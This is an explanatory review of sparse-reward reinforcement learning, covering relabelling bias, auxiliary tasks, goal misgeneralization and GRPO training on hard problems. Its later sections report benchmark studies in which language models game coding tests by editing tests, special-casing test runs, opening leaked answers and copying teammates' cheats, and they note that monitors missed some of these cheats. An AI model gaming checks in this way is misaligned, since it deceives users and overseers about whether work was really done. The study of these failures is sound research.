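Suppose a faulty lift takes the robot to one of ten floors at random. The robot rides it 1,000 times, aiming for each floor 100 times. Of the 100 rides meant for floor 5, ten arrive there. But about 100 of the 1,000 rides end on floor 5, and relabelling stores all of them as successful trips to floor 5. The robot now has 200 records with floor 5 as the goal, and 110 of them are successes, so it estimates the chance of reaching floor 5 at 55% instead of 10%.

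In general, if the true chance is p and the agent stores k relabelled copies of each ride, the estimate is

$$\frac{p+k}{1+k}$$

With one copy, the apparent success rate is never below 50%, however small p is. With four copies, which worked well in the robot arm tasks, the lift appears to succeed 82% of the time. The error is therefore largest for goals that the agent rarely reaches.

This can change which route the robot takes. Suppose a ramp always leads to floor 5 but takes 100 steps. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.99, the ramp is worth about 0.37 and the lift is worth 0.1. After relabelling, the lift appears to be worth 0.55, so the robot chooses it and fails nine times in ten.

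The designer could remove the bias by choosing the extra goals without regard to how the run ended. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried something close to this, using random states from the whole of training. Every other strategy they tested solved the pushing and pick-and-place tasks almost perfectly, but this one did not. Goals from later in the same run worked best, but they depend on the outcome.

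### Tasks that train the features

Auxiliary tasks can help an agent learn even if they never control its actions. A neural network's early layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layers use these to choose actions. A rare reward provides little information about which features are useful, so a designer can attach extra outputs to the same features and train them on a signal that is always available.

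*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih et al., 2016) introduced an agent called UNREAL, which trains on three such tasks but chooses its actions using only its main policy. In the first task, it learns which actions would most change the pixels in each part of the screen. In the second, it predicts from three recent images whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. In the third, it practises estimating values on stored experience.

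UNREAL achieved a mean score of 87% of an expert human's on 13 levels of a three-dimensional maze game, compared with 54% for the same agent without the extra tasks. The median was 92%, compared with 45%. On average, UNREAL matched the other agent's best score with a tenth of the experience. These scores come from the best three of the training settings tried, though UNREAL was also less sensitive to the choice of settings.

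When Jaderberg and colleagues instead trained the network to reproduce the image as an auxiliary task, the agent learned faster at first but ended with lower scores than an agent without auxiliary tasks. They suggest that the network focused too much on irrelevant parts of the image. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that a large weight on pixel changes could indirectly draw the agent towards highly random states, as a bonus for prediction error can.

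Learning to predict rewards also requires the agent to receive some. UNREAL draws half its examples for this task from rewarded moments, but it stores only the last 2,000 steps. With random play in Montezuma's Revenge, those steps would include a reward about 0.4% of the time.

Without any reward, the features can deteriorate. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) analysed this in a simplified model with very many outputs, each with fixed final weights. If Φ is the table of features, with one row per state, and P contains the probabilities of moving between states, then with zero reward the features change as

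$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = \gamma P\Phi - \Phi$$

Each state's features move towards γ times the average features of the states that follow it. Since γ is below 1, all the features shrink towards zero, and the network loses its ability to tell states apart. If a reward then arrives, the agent has trouble learning from it.

The proposed remedy is to invent random rewards and have extra outputs predict them. The predictions themselves are useless, but making them keeps the features from collapsing. In tests on Atari games, an agent with random targets did particularly well in Montezuma's Revenge. It also unexpectedly improved in games with frequent rewards, although it was unstable in one of them, Seaquest. But when the researchers made the rewards sparse in three other games, no agent learned to play them, with or without auxiliary tasks.

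Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the collapse by counting the independent directions in which the features vary across 5,000 game states. In Montezuma's Revenge, random targets raised both this number and the score over three runs. But they report that the same targets can slow learning in complex games with frequent rewards, presumably because the random rewards interfere with the real one. This is less favourable than the 2021 result.

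*The Value-Improvement Path* (2020) similarly notes that predicting the values of other reward functions biases the features, which can help when the task reward is sparse. One way to avoid the bias is to have the extra outputs predict the primary reward under different policies. But if no policy has earned that reward, all those predictions are zero too.

Lyle and colleagues also found a remedy that needs no invented rewards. They trained extra outputs to keep their initial values, which preserves the original features. This substantially improved scores in Montezuma's Revenge without any special exploration method, so poor exploration is only part of the reason agents fail in such games.

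### If the primary reward never arrives

Separate training keeps the auxiliary rewards out of the main policy's objective, but they can still influence its behaviour. In the block-stacking test, the agent that never carried out its auxiliary tasks still stacked the blocks occasionally. Riedmiller and colleagues suggest that layers shared with the auxiliary policies biased it towards touching and lifting, both of which stacking requires. A delivery robot that shares layers with a door-opening policy might similarly tend to open doors, whether or not this helps it deliver anything.

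When the primary reward arrives often enough, it can correct such habits. If the room is sealed, the reward never arrives and nothing corrects them, so the main policy's behaviour depends on its starting parameters, the shared features and the experience it happened to receive. The designer has kept the stated objective unchanged but has not determined the behavioural objective, which is the goal that best predicts what the trained policy does.

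The other parts of these systems also have no reward to learn from. The scheduler keeps choosing tasks at random, and the controller in the StarCraft method has no basis for preferring one policy to another. In action guidance, the auxiliary agent hands over control on a fixed timetable, even if the main agent has not yet earned a reward. With relabelling, the robot learns to reach many other places, but every attempt to enter the sealed room still fails. When told to go there, it relies on what its network generalises from the goals it has reached, so it might wait outside the door.

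A system with separate policies may still contain a usable fallback. If the robot practised returning to base as an auxiliary task, it has a policy that can take it there from many parts of the building. But the scheduler learned when to run that policy based on how often a delivery followed, so the designer still has to add a rule for when the robot should give up on the delivery and return to base.

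## Which goal a trained policy ends up pursuing

A planner computes its actions from the objective it is given. If it sends the delivery robot to the wrong room, either the objective or its model of the building is wrong. Training a network, by contrast, changes its parameters so that actions that tended to come before a reward become more frequent, and several goals may fit the resulting behaviour equally well.

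*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) distinguishes a policy's behavioural objective, the goal its actions suggest, from the intended objective, the reward used in training. Suppose a robot trains only in buildings where the room it should reach is at the end of a corridor. If it then drives to the end of the corridor in a building where the room is halfway along, its behavioural objective is the end of the corridor. The term describes what the robot does and does not imply that its network represents a goal internally.

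### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

In reward hacking, a policy gets the reward without producing the result the designer wanted, as the boat did when it circled for points. In goal misgeneralization, the reward was right, but the policy learned another goal that matched it in training. Langosco and colleagues tell them apart by the policy's score on the training reward at the moment it misbehaves:

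| Failure | Example | Score on the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The robot drives back and forth to collect progress rewards | High |
| Goal misgeneralization | The robot drives competently past the room to the end of the corridor | Low |
| Loss of capability | The robot gets stuck against a wall | Low |

The same surrogate reward can cause both reward hacking and goal misgeneralization. A robot rewarded for progress may drive back and forth to collect the reward, which is reward hacking, and keep doing so after the designer removes the reward, which is goal misgeneralization.

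*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises a formal account of reward hacking, in which a surrogate reward is hackable if it ranks some policy above another that is better by the true reward. This condition is easily met, and maximising a hackable surrogate does not always do harm. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example in which two valuable features, happiness and beauty, compete for limited resources. An optimiser that counts only happiness ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This is a loss if it started with 3 of each, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each. A robot that hardly ever delivers is like the optimiser that started with 2 of each. It loses few deliveries by pursuing a surrogate, so the designer may not notice that anything is wrong.

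Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of capability by comparing two explanations of the path the policy took. In the first, the path came from an agent seeking some goal, averaged over many possible goals. In the second, it came from a device that uses a fixed rule to choose actions from what it observes, averaged over many possible rules. They count the case as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and the agent explains the path better. On paths they constructed in a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong cell came from an agent, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

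Their definition doesn't formally specify what counts as low reward, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes. This omission matters for goals that agents rarely reach. If the best policy delivers one parcel in 20, it has a 38% chance of failing 19 times in a row, so a run of failures is weak evidence of which goal the robot is pursuing.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the policy be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. By that definition, a robot that waits outside a sealed room is not an example of goal misgeneralization, whatever it has learned to pursue.

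### How a surrogate could become the goal

The argument that agents come to pursue surrogates has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The primary reward seldom arrives during training.
2. A surrogate brings reward often.
3. Training strengthens whatever came before reward.
4. In training, pursuing the surrogate and pursuing the primary goal mostly lead to the same actions.
5. So the policy may keep pursuing the surrogate when the two part.

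Suppose the delivery robot earns a progress reward for each of the 20 steps to the door, and the door is open one day in 100. If the robot reaches the door every day, it collects 2,000 progress rewards for each delivery. Training then mostly reinforces getting closer to the door.

Langosco and colleagues expect policies to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one or that provide more frequent feedback. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

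A designer can try to separate the surrogate from the reward, either with potential-based shaping or by phasing the surrogate out, but neither method guarantees what a network will have learned by the time training stops. In Huang and Ontañón's strategy game, one main agent picked up the habit of gathering resources first, although it was never rewarded for gathering.

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward need not become the thing an agent pursues. In policy gradient methods, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. An agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin learns to recognise rubbish and pick it up, but nothing in this process requires it to care about the reward itself. Turner would call it a reward optimiser only if it reliably preferred reward to a finished task when it could have only one.

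Turner argues that proofs that learning converges to the policy with the highest reward don't settle the question, because they assume the agent tries everything. A real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. One commenter replied that developers typically use gradient descent to find policies that achieve a lot of reward. Turner answers this kind of argument by saying that selecting for one thing also selects for whatever goes along with it. If the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reaching the goal selects equally for reaching red objects. A follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, responds to the objection that language models now exploit flawed tests by saying that the original essay was about the reward signal itself.

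Turner's account supports the premise that training strengthens what came before reward, but it weakens the inference that this produces a goal. If rewarding a robot for deliveries doesn't automatically make it care about reward, then rewarding it for progress doesn't automatically make it care about progress. The robot may learn only a set of habits, such as turning left at the lobby. In a new building, those habits would leave it lost, whereas a robot that had learned the wrong goal would head competently for the wrong place. Only experiments can show whether a network has learned habits or a goal.

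### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points, and it is worth 10. They trained the agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end. Then they tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random place.

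The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It missed the coin much less often when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin.

Researchers made the end wall permeable to check what the agent was heading for. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which fits the goal "move right" better than "go to the wall". The critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so a designer who relied on the value estimates would have misidentified the agent's goal.

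*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with the same amount of training, and the standard agent again learned the wrong goal. A second agent kept learning in the test levels without reward, and the paper reports that this agent generalised correctly.

Like the coin agent, a mouse agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Seeking yellow objects and seeking lines fitted its training equally well, so it could not have learned from the reward which goal the designer meant.

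None of these agents had a separate reward for the wrong goal, so a designer can't rule out goal misgeneralization by avoiding surrogates. But their primary reward wasn't rare by the end of training, because the trained agent reliably reached the coin. The coin experiment therefore supports the premise that two goals can coincide in training, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a rarely achieved goal.

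### Collecting keys beyond any use

In another of their experiments, the agent learned to pursue a means to its goal, which is closer to a fallback or surrogate. The agent is in a maze with keys and chests, and it is rewarded only for opening chests. Opening each chest uses up one key.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though the delay lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many keys it is carrying, instead of opening the remaining chests.

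Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because picking up a key happens more often than opening a chest. This suggestion, which they didn't test, is the closest their paper comes to the argument about rare rewards. Each chest requires a key, so the agent must pick up at least as many keys as it opens chests. In the training mazes, though, a spare key could nearly always open a chest, so the difference in frequency was probably small. Another explanation is that the agent never had a key it couldn't use, so it never learned when to stop collecting them.

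Shah and colleagues found a similar result in a game where an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. A shield destroys the monster that hits it, but picking one up earns no reward. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to remove the problem, because the agent then spent some time without monsters.

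An agent can also learn to depend on a shortcut when its goal is hard to discover. In another example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and during training an expert showed it the way. By following the expert, the agent avoided losing points through trial and error. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept losing points, although it could observe the losses. It would have scored better by standing still or acting at random.

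In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid written out as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were suboptimal, but 75% of those went towards the key.

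Arghal and colleagues also built grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same grids without a key. Why it picked up the key is uncertain. The model wasn't trained on this task, so it could not have learned to value keys from rewards for opening doors there. It may have learned from text that keys are usually worth having, or it may have treated the prompt's explanation of keys as a hint.

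### Whether more training corrects the goal

If the policy has learned the wrong goal, training on the primary reward might still correct it. Shah and colleagues observed this in a simulated forest, where an agent learned continuously and earned a reward for each tree it cut down. Trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. Early on, the agent was so bad at cutting that getting faster always helped. Its training therefore didn't distinguish between cutting sustainably and cutting as fast as possible. Once it became competent, it cut down nearly every tree. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave some standing.

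The correction depended on trees growing back. When Shah and colleagues set the slowest growth rate to zero, the agent cut down the last tree and could no longer learn from reward.

Even if the primary reward keeps arriving, the policy needs to encounter situations where the two goals require different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) analyses how common these situations must be. Suppose the goals require different actions in a share α of training levels, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal still earns the best possible return in the other levels, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, it can stop at this one when α ≤ ε.

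They then trained agents with different values of α. In a maze with cheese usually in the corner, and in their own version of keys and chests, agents learned the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the right one. In a third environment, where the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough.

A rare primary goal should make this worse. If even the best policy succeeds only 5% of the time in the levels that separate the goals, a policy that ignores the primary goal there loses at most 0.05α. When α is 10%, the loss is at most 0.005, which is easy to miss in training. This follows from the same arithmetic as the theorem, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test it.

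One proposal is to train the agent on the levels where its regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, is highest. A policy that ignores the primary goal has high regret on levels where pursuing the fallback goal doesn't also achieve the primary one, so training concentrates on those levels. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum provably comes within ε of the best return under any mix of the available levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every regret-based method tested learned the right goal when only 1% of the underlying levels distinguished the two goals.

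Selecting levels by regret also keeps the agent from wasting time on impossible goals. If the room is sealed, the best possible return is zero, so regret is zero. Training on the levels with the lowest return would instead concentrate on sealed rooms, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it can leave the agent pursuing the wrong goal.

In practice, the best possible return has to be estimated, and the paper's general-purpose method uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level. If the robot has never delivered a parcel in a particular building, this estimate is zero, as it is for a sealed room. In the version of keys and chests with few chests, where the agent seldom earned a high return by chance, one of the regret-based methods using this estimate did worse than training on randomly chosen levels. When a program that solved each level supplied the true maximum, the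 same method learned the right goal in all three environments, even with only one separating level in 100,000. The remedy is therefore least reliable when success is rare and the designer doesn't know what return is achievable.

### Rewards for lucky successes

An agent may also learn the wrong thing from a rare success that was due to luck. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal and Norouzi, 2019) describes an agent in a maze it cannot see. The agent receives written directions, such as "Right, Up, Up, Right", and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.

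If there are no walls in the way, any order of two steps right and two steps up reaches the goal. Of the 256 possible four-step sequences, six reach the goal, so an agent that moves at random succeeds 2.3% of the time. Only one of the six follows the directions. The reward strengthens all six equally, but the five that don't follow the directions will probably fail in the next maze.

The same problem arises when an agent answers questions about a table by writing a short program, and the reward depends only on the answer. If the question is "Which nation won the most silver medals?", a program that picks the first row may happen to name the right nation.

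Let p be the chance that random search finds the right program, and q the chance that it finds a wrong program with the right answer. The share of rewarded programs that are wrong is

$$\frac{q}{p+q}$$

Suppose an agent finds the right program in 1 of every 10,000 attempts, and a wrong program that is rewarded anyway in 1 of every 1,000. Then 91% of the rewarded programs are wrong. If the right program is ten times rarer, 99% are wrong. The rarer real success is, the more the agent learns from accidental successes, unless those become rarer too.

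Testing each program on many questions would expose most of those that succeed by accident. Agarwal and Norouzi instead had the system learn an auxiliary reward from features of each attempt, and adjusted that reward so that the trained agent did well on questions held back from training. They combined this with a search method that collects many different successful programs. The system improved on earlier results by 1.2% on one set of table questions and 2.4% on another. These gains reflect both the reward and the search method, so they don't show how much accidental success had held agents back.

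Lucky success falls between reward hacking and goal misgeneralization. On a single question, it is reward hacking, because the agent got the reward with a wrong program. Over all questions, it is closer to goal misgeneralization, because the right program earns the most reward but the agent learned something else that matched it on the examples it saw.

### Whether rare success is the cause

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove a result that depends on how rarely an agent can reach its goal. The agent in their example starts in a common state and moves with small probability ε per step to an intermediate state, the means. From there it can move to the end, which has a reward of M, and then back to the common state. Each step at the means gives a reward of −1, and the agent can stay there for any number of steps.

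With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the means a reward x instead of the cost. Staying there earns x per step, which is better than going round whenever

$$x > \frac{\varepsilon M}{1+\varepsilon}$$

| Chance per step of leaving the common state | Average length of a round | Reward on the means that makes staying optimal |
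|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 steps | Above 1.82 |
| 0.01 | 102 steps | Above 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 1,002 steps | Above 0.02 |

The less often the agent can reach the end, the smaller the mistake needed to make it stay at the means forever. Staying scores −1 per step under the true reward, which is the worst possible result.

Designers may make this mistake even without writing a surrogate. Many systems learn a reward from people's choices, and people often choose something for what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream for her health. Her AI assistant may conclude that she enjoys vegetables more. They prove that if people judge each step partly by where it leads, a common method of learning rewards can assign the value of the end to the means.

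Their theorem is about reward hacking, because the policy is optimal for the wrong reward. It doesn't show that a network trained on the right reward is more likely to learn the wrong goal when success is rare.

None of the experiments on goal misgeneralization varied how sparse the primary reward was. Langosco and colleagues varied how often the coin was out of its usual place, Shah and colleagues varied episode length, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of levels that separate the goals. The link between rarely succeeding and pursuing surrogates is therefore an inference from the theory, the counting arguments and the suggestion about keys.

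A direct test could use the keys-and-chests maze with chests that give a reward every time, one time in ten, or one time in a hundred, and count the surplus keys each agent collects. Researchers would have to train all the agents until they opened chests equally well, because a rarer reward also slows learning, and a less skilled agent might collect surplus keys for that reason alone.

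## Language models on tasks they rarely solve

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The model is the policy, and each attempt at a problem is an episode. The reward is sparse, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On the hardest problems, the model may never earn a reward above 0.

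### Comparing attempts in a group

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the group's average. If n attempts earn rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of attempt i is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, the average reward is 0.0625, so the success has an advantage of about 0.94 and each failure about −0.06. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

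A model that succeeds with probability p per attempt fails all n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 16, that is 98.4%, so on average one in 63 groups of 16 attempts contains a success.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from this kind of training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the task at all. The book notes that a flat reward is normal at the start of a run, so the developers could not have identified the problem from the first few steps.

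Problems that a model rarely solves are common. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a model with 4 billion parameters made 32 attempts at each problem in a maths training set and solved fewer than half of them at least once. Many training systems skip any problem on which all attempts earn the same reward. This saves computing time but removes the hardest problems from training, whether or not the model could eventually have learned to solve them.

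### Remedies that need a first success

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested four training methods on a puzzle that their model never solved. The puzzle describes a star-shaped network with ten branches of length ten, and the model has to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The methods were:

- a variant of GRPO with no added remedy
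- VinePPO, which runs extra attempts from before and after each step of a solution and rewards the step if it raises the success rate
- progress rewards, which do much the same but use a different model, called the prover, to finish the extra attempts
- best-of-N training, which aims for at least one correct answer in several attempts

All four stayed at zero, but all worked on a smaller network with three branches of length three, where the model already succeeded about 20% of the time before training.

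VinePPO rewards a step for improving the chance of success, much as potential-based shaping does with a good potential. It estimates that chance from extra attempts, so if they all fail, the estimate is zero both before and after each step, and no step gets a reward.

Better provers solved that problem, but the trained model still never found a path. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers that could solve the large network 65% and 85% of the time, and these gave non-zero step rewards about 50% and 60% of the time. The trained model's answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words that filled the available space. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers worked too differently from the model for their rewards to be useful. They did not show that the repetition earned reward, so it may have resulted from unstable training rather than from exploiting the reward.

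In some runs, best-of-N training also made the model output repeated characters. When nearly every attempt fails, this method gives failures a very large weight, and pushing the model away from them damages its ability to write.

Prakash and Buvanesh then kept the basic GRPO variant and changed only the training problems. When half the networks had five branches of length five, the model learned to solve the large ones too. Other easy networks did not help. With two branches of length five, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. With five branches of length two, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections. In both cases, the training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half. Mixing all four kinds of network worked, so a designer may not need to know the right difficulty in advance.

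Qu and colleagues found the opposite with maths problems. They trained a model on 256 hard problems mixed with 256 easier ones that it solved about 30% of the time. The model solved fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on those alone. They attribute this to interference, in which training keeps improving the model on problems where it already earns reward, at the expense of the others.

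In a smaller test that paired one easy problem with one hard problem, training on the easy problem greatly slowed progress on the hard one when the two were unrelated, but much less when they were closely related. This may explain why the two papers disagree, since small and large networks require the same kind of search, whereas two maths problems may have little in common. The network result also comes from a single puzzle and a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

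Qu and colleagues also tried rewarding more varied word choice, which is similar to giving an agent an exploration bonus. This made the text increasingly random but didn't make more of the hard problems solvable.

### Starting from part of a solution

A hint can produce a first success without changing the reward. It works like the lobby policy in the corridor example, which brings the robot to a point where it can reach the room by chance.

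*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates how much a hint can help. Suppose the model makes K attempts alone, each with success probability p. If they all fail, it makes K_g attempts with a hint, each with success probability s. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K(1-s)^{K_g}$$

With p = 0.001, s = 0.2 and eight attempts of each kind, this is 83%. Sixteen attempts without a hint give 1.6%.

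Hints can greatly raise the success rate. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), a model's average reward on hard maths problems rose from 0.091 without help to 0.790 with the longest partial solution the researchers supplied. However, the model will not have hints when people use it, so what it learns with them has to carry over to problems without them.

Qu and colleagues tested this with problems that their model had failed in all 128 attempts. Their method has three steps:

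1. For each problem, they take a solution written by a person or another source and find the shortest opening section that lets the model succeed at least once.
2. They train the model on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings.
3. They test it on the problems without any help.

The model solved about 10% more of the hard problems than it did with standard training. On competition maths, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 48% before training to as much as 58%.

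Qu and colleagues also ran a version in which they told the model not to repeat or rephrase any of the hint. The model did better on problems with hints but worse on those without. They think that restating and checking the hint takes the model through earlier stages of the problem, which it can also reach without a hint.

This method takes hints from an existing solution, so it cannot help with a problem that nobody has solved.

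### Small rewards that count in full

A designer can also give partial credit, such as for each test a program passes or for formatting an answer correctly. Failed attempts then earn different scores, so the model can learn from them.

Even a small amount of partial credit can compete with the real goal in a common version of GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all 16 attempts fail but four earn 0.01 for correct layout, those four have an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. The advantages would be the same if the four had solved the problem and earned 1.

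If one of the attempts solves the problem, the standard deviation is much larger and the 0.01 hardly matters. Partial credit therefore has the most influence on problems that the model never solves. It may teach the model to produce neat wrong answers, or programs that always return the same value because it happens to pass a few tests. Leaving out the division, as some versions of GRPO do, avoids the rescaling, but then a small partial credit produces only a small update.

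### Tests that contradict the instructions

A trained model may still face a task that it can't do honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by changing the tests in two sets of coding problems. In one version of each task, a single test requires a wrong answer. In the other, the tests contradict each other, for example by requiring two different results for the same input.

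Zhong and colleagues told the models to follow the written instructions rather than the tests, and not to modify the tests. A model can pass only by breaking one of these rules, so its pass rate is also its cheating rate. They used 103 contest problems and 349 repairs to real software, each in both versions. For the repairs, they checked that the changed tests rejected both the original correct solution and the unrepaired program.

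GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software repairs with one wrong test, but on only 2.9% of the contest problems with one. On the repairs with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 about 50% and o3 49%. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others also wrote programs that behaved differently when a test was running.

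The models cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, possibly because cheating also requires some understanding of the program. Repeated failure increased cheating too. When the models could see which tests had failed and resubmit several times, their average cheating rate on contradictory repairs rose from 33% to 38%, and their success rate on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

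Wording had a much larger effect, as did an option to stop and ask for human help:

| Tasks with contradictory tests | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Contest problems, loose wording | 92% | Over 85% |
| Contest problems, strictest wording | 1% | 33% |
| Software repairs, strict wording | 54% | 49% |
| Software repairs, strict wording and an option to stop | 9% | 12% |

The loosest wording told the model to both follow the instructions and pass all the tests, which was impossible. The strictest told it to stop if it found a faulty test and explain the fault. The drop from 92% to 1% doesn't isolate the effect of forbidding cheating, because the strictest wording also gave the model a fallback.

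Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered performance on the original tasks. When the models could read the tests but not change them, they performed normally on the original tasks, but some still found other ways to cheat.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a limitation of this design. If a task is obviously impossible, a model may treat the test as a mistake, fix it and report what it did. This breaks the rules that Zhong and colleagues set, but a user might not consider it cheating.

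### Cheating by models of 2026

Anthropic tests its models on impossible coding problems and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany the models. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on one of these cards, Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time, or 20% when the prompt warned against it. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%. A summary by allthings.how gives 45% and 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, so the warning reduced cheating much more in Opus 4.7 than in Opus 4.6.

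A warning can also increase cheating. On impossible tasks that required operating a graphical interface, Opus 4.6 cheated 24% of the time without a warning and 31.6% with one, according to the same notes.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used coding problems with one faulty test, which the model could report. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. The added sentence did not permit cheating, which the instructions still forbade.

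Other agents' behaviour had an even stronger effect. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated too. Seeing only honest failures also increased cheating, from 0% to 14% when six teammates had failed. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the commercial models. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat.

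CheatBench uses tasks that look possible but are often very hard. Each task contains a clue to something the agent shouldn't use, such as another candidate's answer. Averaged over ten categories, cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47%.

Cheating rates are higher than the averages on the tasks where honest success is least likely. In the mathematical research category, an agent has to prove an open conjecture, and opening a file with a claimed proof counts as cheating. All nine agents did this in at least half of their runs. Opus 5.5 did it in 62% and GPT-6 Astra in 90%. These tasks differ from the others in more than difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show that difficulty caused the cheating.

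A change to a chess task provides more direct evidence. Phan and colleagues first asked agents to beat the best chess programs in existence. When they instead asked agents to show chess ability with other players, cheating fell sharply. Setting a less extreme goal can work better than adding a rule. Reminders such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating in their tests but didn't stop it. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, a prompt stressing valid methods lowered the cheating rate by only about 6 percentage points, from above 50%.

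### How training can reward cheating

GRPO reinforces a successful cheat just as it would an honest success. If one attempt in a group passes by cheating while 15 honest attempts fail, training makes the cheat more likely and the honest attempts slightly less likely.

This matters most for problems the model rarely solves, because most of the rewarded attempts may then be cheats. Similarly, most rewarded programs can be wrong programs that produced the right answer by luck.

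Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. Its cheating rate on contest problems from ImpossibleBench, which it had not seen in training, rose from 3% to 38%. When they trained the model beforehand to follow a written set of rules, including never to game an evaluation, it still learned to cheat on coding tasks. Continuing to reward it for following the rules on other prompts during the coding training didn't reduce the cheating either.

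After the same coding training, models that had earlier learned the rules still cheated less than the original model on simple text tasks unlike the coding ones. But automated monitors caught a smaller share of these models' cheats on the coding tasks.

Learning to cheat may also lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, in which language models discovered how to exploit coding tasks during training and then misbehaved in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody had trained the models to misbehave there.

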